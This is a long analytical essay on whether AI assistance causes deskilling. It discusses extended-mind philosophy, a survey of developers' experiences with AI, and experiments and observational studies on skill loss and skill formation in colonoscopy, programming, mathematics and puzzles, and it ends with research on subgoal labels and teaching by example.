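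The elasticity probably also varies by occupation. Acemoglu and colleagues expect it to be lower in medicine, where professional standards require years of training whether or not an AI is available. Few employers set a minimum amount of training for work such as comparing this year's sales with last year's.

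## Whether a borrowed abstraction counts as the person's own

In the ten-period example, the supplier's macros added to the person's power only while the assistant was running. An analyst who has typed "compare years" every morning for three years might object that they can compare years just as someone with a car can get to the next town, and that testing them without the assistant is as artificial as testing a driver without the car. Whether they are right depends on what it means to be able to do something.

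### Two ways of being able

In *De Anima* (II.5), Aristotle distinguishes two senses in which a person is potentially a knower. Every human being is a potential knower in the first sense, because human beings can learn. Someone who has learned grammar is a potential knower in a stronger sense, because they can use that knowledge whenever they like, if nothing external prevents it. Philosophers call these first and second potentiality. Moving from the first to the second takes learning, which changes the person.

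An analyst who can write "compare years" from scratch has second potentiality even while asleep. A new analyst who has never joined two tables has only first potentiality. An analyst who depends on the supplier has second potentiality for running the macro but only first potentiality for making the comparison. If the supplier's service goes down, an analyst who can write the procedure needs only a working computer, while one who can't has to wait for that service to come back or start learning.

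Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991), in *Partners in Cognition*, draw a related distinction between effects *with* a technology, which occur while a person is working with it, and effects *of* a technology, which are the changes that remain when the person works without it. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* illustrates the first kind with a pianist who plays more rhythmically while a metronome is running. The corresponding effect *of* the metronome would be better rhythm once it is off.

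In the first example, which uses invented numbers, the analyst performed two bits better while using the supplier (its "effect with"), but the analyst's unaided skill did not change (its "effect of"). After six months with the tutor, the analyst's unaided skill was one bit higher than at the start. Deskilling is a negative "effect of", meaning that a person's unaided skill falls below its starting level.

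Salomon and colleagues argue that both kinds of effect depend on how mindfully the person engages with the technology. They also ask whether ability belongs to the person and machine together, which emphasizes how well the partnership performs, or to the person, which emphasizes what the person takes away from it. The analyst who makes the car comparison holds the first view.

### The extended-mind argument

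The best-known defense of that view comes from Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*. They imagine two people who want to visit a museum in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries, so he looks up the address. Both walk to 53rd Street. Applied to macros, the argument runs as follows:

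1. What makes something a belief is how it guides a person's actions, wherever the person keeps it.
2. Otto's notebook guides his actions as Inga's memory guides hers.
3. So Otto believes that the museum is on 53rd Street even before he opens the notebook.
4. What is true of facts is also true of procedures.
5. So a procedure that a person always has available, trusts and readily uses is part of that person's abilities.

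Clark and Chalmers support the first premise with the video game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it mentally takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. If a brain implant did the turning, most people would call it part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently.

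The philosopher Brie Gertler separates this part of the argument, which is about processing, from the notebook part, which is about beliefs. A running macro resembles the Tetris button, but the analyst claims to have an ability even when the macro isn't running. That claim also requires the notebook part, extended from facts to procedures. *"The Extended Mind"--Extended* (Fulda, 1998) makes that extension.

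Most objections are to the second premise. One is that real abilities are portable, whereas Otto can lose his notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that Inga can lose access to her memory too, such as when she is asleep or drunk. They think the resource has to be generally available when the person needs it. They list four features that make Otto's case convincing. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when its information is relevant, he can get at the information easily, he trusts it automatically, and he consciously accepted it when he wrote it down. They are less sure that the fourth is necessary.

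### A calculator, an editable macro and a subscription

These conditions give different results for three tools the analyst might use.

| Condition | Pocket calculator | Macro the analyst can read and edit | Subscription service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular use | Yes, if the analyst relies on it for sums | Yes, if the analyst uses it for every comparison | Yes, while the subscription lasts |
| Easy access | Yes, if the analyst carries it | Yes, if the file is on their computer | Yes, except during outages |
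| Automatic trust | Yes | Yes | Yes, even after a change nobody announced |
| Past acceptance | Of the calculator, but not of each answer | Yes, if the analyst has read it | Only of the version the analyst checked |

The calculator largely meets the conditions. Clark and Chalmers say that a calculator is connected closely enough to its owner if it is always there when needed. The fourth condition fits poorly because a calculator gives answers its owner has never seen, but its method never changes, and the owner has had years to find out that it works.

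Whether the editable macro meets the fourth condition depends on what the analyst does. In 1996, Hmelo and Guzdial distinguished black-box scaffolding, which does part of a task for the learner without showing how, from glass-box scaffolding, which lets the learner see how it works so they can eventually take over. The supplier's macro is a black box if the analyst can only type its name, and could serve as a glass box if they can open it. An analyst who opens it, follows the steps and decides that they are right has accepted the procedure much as Otto accepted the address.

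Emile, a program for high-school students described by Guzdial (1999) in *Supporting Learners as Users*, shows how using borrowed components can lead to writing one's own. Students learned physics by programming simulations. At first, Emile didn't let them type code, so they combined ready-made components from a library and customized them in fixed ways. Students who felt ready could turn off this restriction and write their own components to combine with the borrowed ones. The students built four simulations in three weeks and learned both physics and programming.

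Guzdial also gave university students a library of 13 finished programming projects, with reusable code and explanations at several levels of detail. The students did better on a design problem in the final exam than an earlier class did on a similar one, although the two classes may have differed in other ways. They found the library confusing, and they most valued comparing projects with each other. Reading "compare years" beside "compare quarters" might similarly help the analyst see which steps belong to any comparison and which depend on the calendar.

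Guzdial adds that some support should be permanent, because removing it would give the learner something new and unnecessary to learn. This is a good reason to let the analyst keep the calculator.

The subscription service is the hardest case for the argument. Clark and Chalmers allow for occasional disconnection, so outages alone aren't a problem. But suppose the provider changes "compare years" overnight so that it counts returned goods as sales. Clark and Chalmers describe a twin of Otto whose notebook wrongly puts the museum on 51st Street, and they conclude that he believes it is there. By the same reasoning, the analyst's own ability changed overnight, though the analyst would more naturally say that the tool had broken.

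If the analyst must have accepted a macro in the past for it to count as their own, the new version doesn't count, but Clark and Chalmers doubt this condition. Without it, the analyst's automatic trust in the macro counts in favor of its being their own, even though that trust stops them from noticing the change. Clark and Chalmers ask what Otto believes if someone tampers with his notebook, and leave the question open.

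The provider can also withdraw the service. Clark and Chalmers answer worries about theft by pointing out that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain, yet this mere possibility doesn't deprive her of her beliefs. But the end of a subscription may be more than a mere possibility. If the employer holds the contract, the analyst will lose the macro when they leave the company. At most, the argument shows that the analyst has the ability while in that job.

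Clark and Chalmers also accept that another person, such as a secretary or an accountant, can serve the same role as the notebook. By that reasoning, an analyst with a helpful colleague would have some of the colleague's skills. This may be a reasonable way to describe how well the pair works, but an employer hiring only one of them needs to know which one can build the reports.

The argument gives good reasons to count a dependable macro as part of the analyst's present power, as the ten-period example does, but no reason to expect that power to last after the connection ends.

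A borrowed abstraction can differ from one a person wrote even if it doesn't matter where knowledge is stored. In *Person-plus*, Perkins (1993) proposes that thinking and learning depend on how a person can access knowledge, whether it is in the head or in a notebook. Access includes finding the knowledge quickly, having it in a usable form, and being able to build new things from it. An analyst can find a sealed "compare years" abstraction as easily as one they wrote, but they can't use its parts to build anything new.

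### Handing over the lower-level work

The analyst could also concede that the macro isn't theirs and deny that this matters. In *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911), the philosopher and mathematician Alfred North Whitehead wrote that civilization advances by increasing the number of important operations people can perform "without thinking about them". He compared operations of thought to cavalry charges, which are limited in number, require fresh horses and should come only at decisive moments. An argument that deskilling is harmless can start from this idea:

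1. People can attend to only a few things at a time.
2. A reliable tool frees the attention that a lower-level task used to take.
3. People use the freed attention for higher-level work.
4. They can do the higher-level work well without being able to do the lower-level task.
5. So losing the lower-level skill does little harm, and people achieve more overall.

The first two premises are consistent with the theory of bounded rationality. Whether the third holds depends on the job, since a manager might fill the time saved with more requests of the same kind.

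Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. It seems true of long division. An analyst who has forgotten how to do it on paper can still choose which two columns to divide, and would still suspect a mistake if sales appeared to grow by 4,000%. The premise is less convincing for joining tables. If some shops are listed twice, a join can double-count their sales and inflate the regional totals by a believable amount. An analyst who has never worked through a join may not think to check for duplicates. Losing a lower-level skill is safer when the errors it used to prevent are easy to see from the level above.

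Whitehead's remark also covers both an analyst who uses their own abstraction out of habit and one who uses a macro without ever having seen inside it. He was writing about algebraic notation, which is closer to the first case. Notation lets a mathematician carry out steps almost mechanically, but the mathematician still performs them and has learned what the symbols mean.

Perkins takes a position between the two sides. It is often sensible to let an outside source make the decisions, as when someone follows clear instructions for assembling a stereo. But Perkins argues that people should keep higher-order knowledge in their own heads, such as strategies for solving problems and standards for justifying a conclusion. They need this knowledge from moment to moment and in many places, it changes slowly, and there is little of it to remember compared with the facts and procedures of a field.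 On this account, the analyst can hand over the joins but should still know what makes a comparison fair.

Perkins also warns that learners who give up control may never get it back. Schools choose nearly all the problems students work on, so students never practice choosing one, and teachers are then puzzled when students fail to notice uses for their knowledge outside school. An assistant that always suggested which comparison to run could have the same effect on the analyst.

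This division of labor works only if people can acquire the higher-order knowledge without much lower-level practice. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that they can. It argues that intelligence is the process of attempting, failing and revising, and that a finished proof or painting is only a trace of that process. People acquire a capacity by going through the process, and studying the finished products is no substitute. An assistant that makes the attempts and revisions for a learner removes the activity that would have built the capacity.

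This view combines a claim about what intelligence is with a claim about how people acquire it. The first claim doesn't settle whether the analyst has an ability, because Richardson and colleagues use "intelligence" to mean the activity, not a stored competence. Second potentiality is a stored competence, which the analyst still has while eating lunch and not attempting or revising anything. The claim about acquisition is relevant, but it needs evidence, and their paper is theoretical. They cite trials in which unrestricted assistance reduced later unassisted performance, but acknowledge that no randomized trial has followed these capacities over the years in which people normally develop them.

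The first claim is more plausible for some capacities than for others. Few people would say that being good with numbers means doing long division. But suppose a manager asks an analyst whether this year was better than last year. The analyst has to decide whether to compare total sales or only sales at shops that were open in both years, and whether a strike in March should count. Being good at this mostly means noticing and weighing these choices. If an assistant silently makes them all, the analyst gets an answer without exercising that judgment.

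Richardson and colleagues would have the assistant point out such an ambiguity and leave it open. They don't object to all delegation, and they used AI tools to help draft their paper while keeping the ideas their own. They and Perkins would therefore give the analyst similar advice about framing a problem. They are more likely to disagree about a beginner's joins, which Richardson and colleagues would treat as part of how the beginner develops judgment.

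### What developers say they can now do

According to the harmless-deskilling argument, people will take on work they couldn't do before. In August 2026, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues invited 4,000 Microsoft developers to take a survey with an optional question about what they could now do at work because of AI that they couldn't do before (*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, 2026). They received 355 responses and analyzed 331 answers. Three AI models sorted the answers into categories that two of the researchers had approved.

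| What the developer described | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Familiar work, done faster | 45.0% |
| Work beyond their own skill, knowledge or capacity | 24.2% |
| Work they could have done but had put off | 12.7% |
| New work created by AI, such as directing AI agents | 12.4% |
| No specific task | 5.7% |

Choudhuri and colleagues combine the second and third rows into the 36.9% who described work previously beyond their reach. The two groups differ in Aristotle's terms. One developer spent an hour using AI to write a script that saved 80 hours of tedious website updates, and estimated that writing it alone would have taken about 30 hours. This developer already had second potentiality but lacked the time. Another, who had lacked the skills to build deployment pipelines (the automated steps that put new software into use), could now build them. The 24.2% also includes work that would previously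 have taken a whole team, so not all of it reflects missing skills.

These answers are good evidence of what developers attempt with AI and how they experience it, but weaker evidence of how well the work turns out. Choudhuri and colleagues cite a trial in which developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had sped them up. The sample also probably leans toward enthusiasts, since fewer than one in ten of those invited responded and 89.1% of those in the analysis said AI helped them a lot or quite a bit.

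Above all, the question was about effects with AI, meaning what people could do while using it. A developer who had learned to build pipelines and one who would be helpless without the assistant could both truthfully give the same answer, and only testing them without the assistant could show which was which. Some participants did describe learning, including one who had AI set up a series of steps and challenges.

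Choudhuri and colleagues recognize this limit. They describe what developers gain first as "reach, which is not yet understanding", and warn of the "hollow orchestrator", who keeps approving work they can no longer follow. One participant already worried that "as my own domain knowledge gets stale, the chances that I miss something ...".

### A test of ownership

Anyone who wants to know how far an abstraction belongs to a person can check four things.

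| What to check | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Availability | Count how often the person needed the abstraction last month and couldn't use it, and ask whether they would still have it in another job |
| Control | Find out who can change or withdraw it without the person's agreement |
| Understanding | Ask the person to predict its result in a new case and to name a case where it would fail |
| Adapting or rebuilding | Remove the assistant, wait a few weeks, and ask the person to change the procedure for a new purpose or write it again |

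Only the last check can establish that the abstraction is the person's own. The other three show how safely the person can borrow it. An analyst who has forgotten long division can rely on a calculator for years, because it is available and nobody will change it overnight. A closed subscription service may be highly available to the same analyst but pass none of the other checks, and its availability makes it easy to overlook how much the analyst depends on the provider.

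Understanding an abstraction is useful even to someone who couldn't rebuild it. When the company moves to thirteen periods, an analyst who has read the macro may notice that the totals are wrong and tell the provider which step to fix, even if they couldn't fix it themselves. An analyst who could rebuild "compare years" in a day still needs access to it if the meeting starts in twenty minutes.

The result can also differ between levels of an abstraction. An analyst who can change twelve months to thirteen periods but can't write the join has made the outer procedure partly their own and borrowed the join inside it. Every library depends on borrowed parts at some level. Someone who writes "compare years" from a blank page still uses a join operation that software engineers wrote, and probably couldn't write that operation themselves.

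The last check therefore has to specify which tools the person may keep. It could reasonably allow tools they can expect to have in any similar job and that nobody is likely to change without warning. The analyst could then keep a spreadsheet but not a subscription to one company's assistant. If an assistant became as common and stable as spreadsheets, the analyst could keep that too, and their comparison with the car would be fair. Failing the check doesn't mean that the analyst has made a mistake, since they may have had good reasons not to learn, but that choice may affect how much credit or blame the assistant deserves.

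## Deskilling and skills that never form

An analyst who can't rebuild "compare years" may have forgotten how, may never have learned, or may have spent the time getting good at something else. The analyst may also believe they could rebuild it. People call all four "deskilling", although each takes different evidence to establish.

| What happened | Example | What a study has to compare |
|---|---|---|
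| Lost a skill | An analyst who used to write joins by hand can no longer do it | The same person's unassisted work before and after |
| Never formed a skill | A new analyst has always had the supplier and has never written a join | Similar people who learned with and without the assistant |
| Moved to other skills | An analyst has stopped writing joins and become good at checking the assistant's tables | Tests of both the old skill and the new one |
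| Misjudged their own skill | An analyst expects to write a join easily during an outage, and can't | What the person predicts and what they then do alone |

Most of the randomized experiments are about skills that people never formed, and not about deskilling in the strict sense.

### Lost skill: doctors and colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared this rate before and after four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After its introduction, the system turned on or off automatically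 depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others.

| | Three months before AI | Three months after, AI off | Three months after, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% was statistically significant (p = 0.0089). It appeared in all four clinics, and only four of the doctors improved.

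But the study compares one three-month period with the next, and no clinic went without AI in the second period, so anything else that changed could have lowered the rate. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggests that the heavier workload could have left the doctors tired or short of time.

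The patients were also younger in the second period, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and adenomas are much more common in older people. Over both periods, the doctors found them in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones. Age can't explain the whole fall, because the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues also adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline. But they couldn't adjust for everything, and for more than a third of the patients they didn't know the reason for the examination.

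Some of the fall may be regression to the mean, in which a more ordinary result tends to follow an unusually high one. The clinic with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, also had the largest fall, 12.1 percentage points.

The doctors did no better with the AI than they had alone a few months earlier, which is puzzling because this kind of AI raises detection in randomized trials. They may have searched less carefully even when the AI was on. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered both of the later figures. A comparison with similar clinics that didn't yet have the AI would have helped settle this, because a change in patients or workload would have shown up there too.

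Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may have changed their habits without losing any skill. Osmani doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy with AI help. A doctor who has stopped scanning the edges of the picture could start again tomorrow, and so still has the skill, an unused ability that Aristotle called second potentiality.

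The Polish doctors were also still using AI on other days, which would have kept such a habit going. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no significant change in unassisted detection after Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, classes the Polish result as a "signal", meaning it comes from a single study or a design open to other explanations. That seems fair. The result is a good reason to run a randomized trial, but it doesn't establish that experts forget their skills.

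### Skills that students and programmers didn't form

Several experiments have assigned people at random to learn with or without an assistant.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues studied high-school students who practiced mathematics and later took an exam without AI. Yao's *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that a standard ChatGPT interface raised practice grades by 48% but lowered exam grades by 17%, compared with students who had no AI. If students without AI had averaged 50 points on both, those with ChatGPT would have averaged 74 in practice and about 42 on the exam.

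Another group had an AI tutor that gave hints instead of full solutions. Their practice grades also rose, but they did not show the loss in the exam. Having an AI available during practice is therefore not enough to cause the loss. However, students with the hint tutor may have learned only about as much as they would have without any AI.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several parts of a program at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. Half had a chat assistant that could write complete, correct solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the ideas behind the library, what pieces of code do, and finding errors.

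According to Anthropic, whose researchers ran the study, programmers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.01). Programmers with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance. All of them completed the second task, however, while four of the 26 people without the assistant ran out of time.

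Results varied widely around the average of 50%. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted the people who had the assistant by how they used it.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find or check errors again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
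| Had it write the code, then asked how the code worked | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people who left the coding or the debugging to the assistant averaged about 33%. The 12 who used it to understand the library averaged about 69%, slightly more than people who had no assistant. But the groups in the table are tiny, and people chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more capable to begin with. Random assignment supports only the overall gap of 17 percentage points.

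The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it measures what people picked up in about half an hour rather than what they would remember weeks later. The assistant, a chat window running GPT-4o, is also now dated. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with coding agents, because people no longer have to work out what to ask. That is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test it.

They also found it hard to keep a comparison group away from AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did in the next, despite explicit warnings. They then switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Undetected cheating would make the assistant look less harmful than it was, because many people in both groups would have had the same help.

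Liu and colleagues' *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* extends the evidence to mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the study as finding that assistance improved people's performance at first but made them less persistent and worse at working alone later. Giving up sooner makes people less likely to form new skills, though it isn't the same as lacking a skill. An analyst who abandons a broken join after two minutes instead of ten gets less practice at repairing joins, even when the assistant is off.

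### Cheap help and costly help

In their own experiment, Wu and colleagues varied the penalty for asking for help. Participants solved puzzles in which they had to put six objects in the order that satisfied five rules. Everyone worked alone at first. For the next 20 minutes, two of the three groups could press a button to reveal the correct place of one object, and then everyone worked alone again. Participants earned one point for each solved puzzle and lost points for each request for help, 0.1 in one group and 0.18 in the other. The "AI" was a simulation that always gave a correct answer.

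| | No AI | Costly AI | Cheap AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 42 | 39 | 43 |
| Average requests for help | None | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| Gain from first to last phase, in correctly placed objects per minute | 1.95 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Time per puzzle in the last phase | 92 seconds | 87 seconds | 112 seconds |

The gains fall in the order one would expect if help replaces practice, but the evidence is weak. The difference between no AI and cheap AI is significant only on a lenient test (one-sided p < 0.10), and an ordinary two-sided test would give a p of about 0.2. All three groups improved and were almost equally accurate in the last phase, but the cheap-AI group took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than the no-AI group. The result may be weak partly because 33 of the 82 people who could ask for help never did.

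Wu and colleagues then looked at how long people worked on each puzzle before asking for help. Suppose two people each spend two minutes on a puzzle and ask once, one after 100 seconds and the other after 10. Their request counts are the same, but the first worked independently for 83% of the time and the second for 8%.

Once the researchers controlled for initial ability, this share predicted how much people improved, but the number of requests didn't. Each extra minute of independent work during the 20 minutes when help was available was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster solutions in the last phase. The effect is barely distinguishable from zero. Participants also chose when to ask, so people who enjoy puzzles may have waited longer and learned faster.

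### Years of practice on a programming site

Hour-long experiments can't show what happens to people who practice with AI for years. Yao follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practice and compete, from 2018 to 2025. The site doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao infers it from how people submit solutions. The signs of AI-like practice are more first-time successes, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick retries. A programmer who works without AI typically submits a program, sees it fail, fixes it and tries again. One who pastes in AI-written code often succeeds at once, and is slower to retry after a failure because they didn't write the code.

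Some of these users had reached the finals of two international contests. Contestants take these finals in person, without AI, after several qualifying rounds. Among active users who had not reached the finals, those whose practice showed more signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly. An increase of one standard deviation in these signs was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, or roughly 6% of the average gain of 300. Among the finalists, there was no significant link.

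Yao explains the contrast by separating people who let AI replace their practice from people who practice with its help. An open site includes both groups. Qualifying rounds without AI exclude many people in the first group, so the AI-like practice that remains is mostly the helpful kind. The link between AI-like practice and slower progress was also about six times as steep among people who started competing after GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, was released in June 2021 as among those who started before 2019. One would expect this if AI were involved, because the newer users had built less skill before it arrived.

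Yao uses "erosion" to mean the failure of skill to form, not the decay of existing skill. But a Codeforces rating measures a person's standing relative to other users, some of whom may be using AI in contests, since the site can't enforce its rule against it. A learner's rating could therefore lag even if they were improving at the usual rate.

Inferring AI use from submissions is also uncertain. Practice styles didn't change abruptly when ChatGPT came out, and some of the shift could come from a gradual change in how people practice. The difference between the finalists and everyone else is barely significant (p = 0.048) and depends on who stayed active. When Yao included less active users, AI-like practice went with slower progress among the finalists too. The finalists also tend to have coaches and teammates, who may help whether or not anyone uses AI.

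### Displaced effort and other explanations

The most natural explanation of these results is displaced effort: people learn less when an assistant does the work through which they would have learned. Yao expresses this as

z = L(e, a)

where z is the skill a person builds, e is the effort they put into practice, a is how much they use AI, and L is the rule that turns practice into skill. Yao assumes that AI makes effort more productive, and that AI without effort builds no skill at all.

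Suppose the skill gained is z = e(1 + a), where e is hours of practice and a = 0.5, meaning that AI makes each hour 50% more productive. An analyst who practices for six hours a month gains 6 units of skill without AI and 9 with it. If having the assistant leads the analyst to practice for only four hours, the gain is 6, the same as without AI, and at three hours it is 4.5. In this example, the assistant helps the analyst learn as long as practice falls by less than a third.

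Yao cites an experiment in which students did a research task with either ChatGPT or web search. Those who used ChatGPT reported about 35% less of the kind of mental effort that builds understanding, and their work was worse.

Spending longer on a task doesn't always mean putting in more effort, though. The programmers who spent longest on the Trio tasks kept asking the assistant to find or check errors, and they had the lowest scores. Shen and Tamkin think people without the assistant learned more because they ran into more errors and resolved them alone. The gap between the two groups' scores was largest on debugging questions, which fits this explanation. An analyst could likewise spend an afternoon going back and forth with the supplier about a broken table and never work out why the join failed.

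Another possible explanation is that slower learners rely on AI more. Random assignment rules this out for the average results of the mathematics students and Trio programmers. It could still explain the results for the Codeforces users and any differences between people who chose to use the same assistant in different ways.

The tests may also favor people who practiced alone, because they work under the same conditions as before, while everyone else has just lost a tool. Some of the deficit might disappear after a day's adjustment. This could explain why the puzzle solvers who had easy access to help were slower afterward but no less accurate. It explains the mathematics results less well, because students with the hint tutor also lost their AI in the exam but did not show the same deficit as those with ordinary ChatGPT. The main difference was that the hints left the solving to the student,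 which makes this comparison the best evidence for displaced effort.

Incentives also matter. Shen and Tamkin told the programmers to finish as fast as they could and paid everyone the same amount, so it made sense to hand the work to the assistant. A programmer who expected to use Trio for years might have used the same assistant to learn the library.

AI doesn't displace effort equally in everyone, either. Yao describes a three-month experiment with patent lawyers who later did a task without AI. Junior lawyers who had used AI did no better on average than those who hadn't, but more of them scored either poorly or well. The researchers took this to mean that AI had sped up learning for some of the juniors and replaced it for others. A study can therefore find no average effect even when some people failed to form a skill.

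### Moving to other skills

Letting one skill decline may free people to improve at another. Shen and Tamkin point out that factory robots turned manual workers into supervisors, and that accounting software let accountants spend less time on calculations and more on tax strategy. An accountant who has become slow at adding up columns may still be a better accountant than before.

These experiments show what people did less well, but none measured whether the same people became better at something else, such as directing an AI or judging its work. Choudhuri and colleagues' survey shows that developers are doing new work created by AI, but not how well they do it. Records of AI use have a similar gap because, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* points out, they capture people applying skills far more readily than people forming them.

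The Trio quiz offers some indirect evidence. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code, partly because they expect remembering exact syntax to matter less as AI tools spread. They tested the skills a person needs to check code an AI has written, and the programmers with the assistant fell furthest behind on finding errors. The result therefore concerns a skill people still need when AI writes the code. An experienced programmer who moves into supervising AI can already find errors, but a beginner who starts out as a supervisor still has to learn how, and handing the debugging to the assistant doesn't seem to teach it.

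### Misjudging one's own skill

A person can be wrong about their skill without having lost any. The evidence is mixed on whether AI makes this kind of error more common. The Trio programmers who had the assistant reported less learning than the others did, so they had some idea of what was happening. But Yao cites experiments by Shaw and Nave in which people accepted AI suggestions with little scrutiny and reported higher confidence even after the AI had made mistakes. Confidence in an answer produced with AI differs somewhat from confidence in one's own ability, though people could easily confuse the two.

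Other people can also misjudge how well someone will do alone. Wu and colleagues predicted participants' solo performance at the end from their performance in the middle phase. The predictions were too high by 0.22 correctly placed objects per minute for people who had used AI, and too low by 0.15 for people who hadn't. These errors are small, since people averaged between three and four objects per minute, but they run in opposite directions. A manager who ranked analysts by their assisted reports might therefore get the order wrong for work during an outage.

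### Task skill and the building of abstractions

These studies all measure how well people do particular tasks. Few if any measure whether people have stopped forming reusable abstractions, and task skill is a poor guide to that. An analyst might do worse on a test of joins but still notice just as quickly that six requests share the same three steps. Another analyst might handle every familiar request perfectly but have stopped writing procedures for new ones.

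The Trio quiz comes fairly close, because it includes questions about concepts such as "nurseries", which programmers use to manage tasks that run at the same time. But Trio's designers invented the nursery, so the quiz tests whether programmers understand an existing abstraction without requiring them to build one.

The logic puzzles came closer still. Some of the objects carried markings that went with particular positions, and a participant who noticed this could use it in later puzzles. That participant would have formed an abstraction over cases on their own. The main results cover speed and accuracy, but not whether anyone noticed the pattern. Help might have removed the need to look for it, or might have made it easier to see by revealing where objects belonged.

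A direct test could use Hernandez Cano and colleagues' Pattern Builder Task. Participants would first build a few patterns alone. Researchers would then randomly assign them to continue alone or to work with an assistant that supplies ready-made helpers. Finally, researchers would remove the assistant and give everyone new targets with a hidden part that nobody had seen before.

The important measures would be how soon people saved that part as a helper and how many steps it cut from their later work, not just how many targets they completed. If people who had received ready-made helpers were slower to save useful ones of their own, the assistant would have affected how they build abstractions. If they did just as well, the losses in the existing experiments might be limited to the specific skills people hadn't practiced. Comparing people's later results with the patterns they built alone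 at the start would show whether anyone had become worse at building abstractions.

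## Assistance that builds the person's own skill

Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested giving learners a name for part of a procedure while still having them carry out the steps themselves. This is a milder kind of help than giving them ready-made abstractions.

### Naming the parts of a procedure

A subgoal label is a short name for what a group of steps achieves. In the 1990s, Richard Catrambone gave university students worked examples of probability problems. Each solution included finding a total, such as how many briefcases a group of lawyers owned, by multiplying and adding. Some students saw a label on those steps and others saw the same steps without one. The label made little difference when a new problem used the same steps, but when the total required a different calculation, students who had seen the label were more likely to find it.

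Catrambone proposes that a label leads learners to treat the steps as a group and ask why they belong together. The answer is the group's purpose, which stays the same when the steps change. This would explain why even a Greek letter could work as a label for students who knew enough mathematics to figure out the purpose themselves.

The company's move from twelve months to thirteen periods is the same kind of change. An analyst who thinks of the first steps of "compare years" as "make the two years comparable" has a reason to check the calendar, while one who remembers only a list of joins and sums does not.

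Lauren Margulieux, Mark Guzdial and Catrambone found a similar benefit in programming in 2012. People with no programming experience learned to build phone apps from instructions with or without labels. Those given labels did better on new tasks, including a week later.

Learners can also make their own labels, which seems closer to building an abstraction. In 2015, Briana Morrison, Margulieux and Guzdial compared given labels with self-made ones in an introductory programming task. Students given labels didn't improve as expected, and which approach worked better depended on the rest of the teaching material. Margulieux and Catrambone later found that novices who made their own labels did best with either hints or feedback on their attempts, and that getting both was no better.

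A complete beginner may need to be given labels for groups of steps, because they can't yet tell which steps belong together. Someone who knows a little more can probably learn more by naming the groups themselves and having somebody check the names.

The benefit may be smaller over a whole course. In a study of 265 introductory programming students, Margulieux, Morrison and Adrienne Decker taught half of them with subgoal labels for a semester. Those students did better on quizzes taken within a week of learning a procedure, but not significantly better on exams. Fewer of them dropped out or failed, so the labels may have helped struggling students most.

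A learner who is given labels for the parts of a procedure still has to do all the work. These experiments are good evidence that an assistant can help by dividing a procedure into parts, but they don't show that people learn from being given a finished procedure.

### Simple examples with reusable parts

Examples can also show a learner which parts are reusable. In 2025, Huang Ham, Bonan Zhao and colleagues asked people to use only example necklaces to teach "motifs", short sequences of beads that a learner could recombine into new necklaces. The teachers' necklaces were simpler than suitable ones chosen at random, and other people recovered the motifs better from the simpler necklaces.

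The researchers explain this with a model in which the teacher prefers examples that can be described briefly. A necklace that repeats one motif and then another is easy to describe once the learner has found the motifs, so the motifs stand out. A complicated necklace can be divided in many ways that fit equally well.

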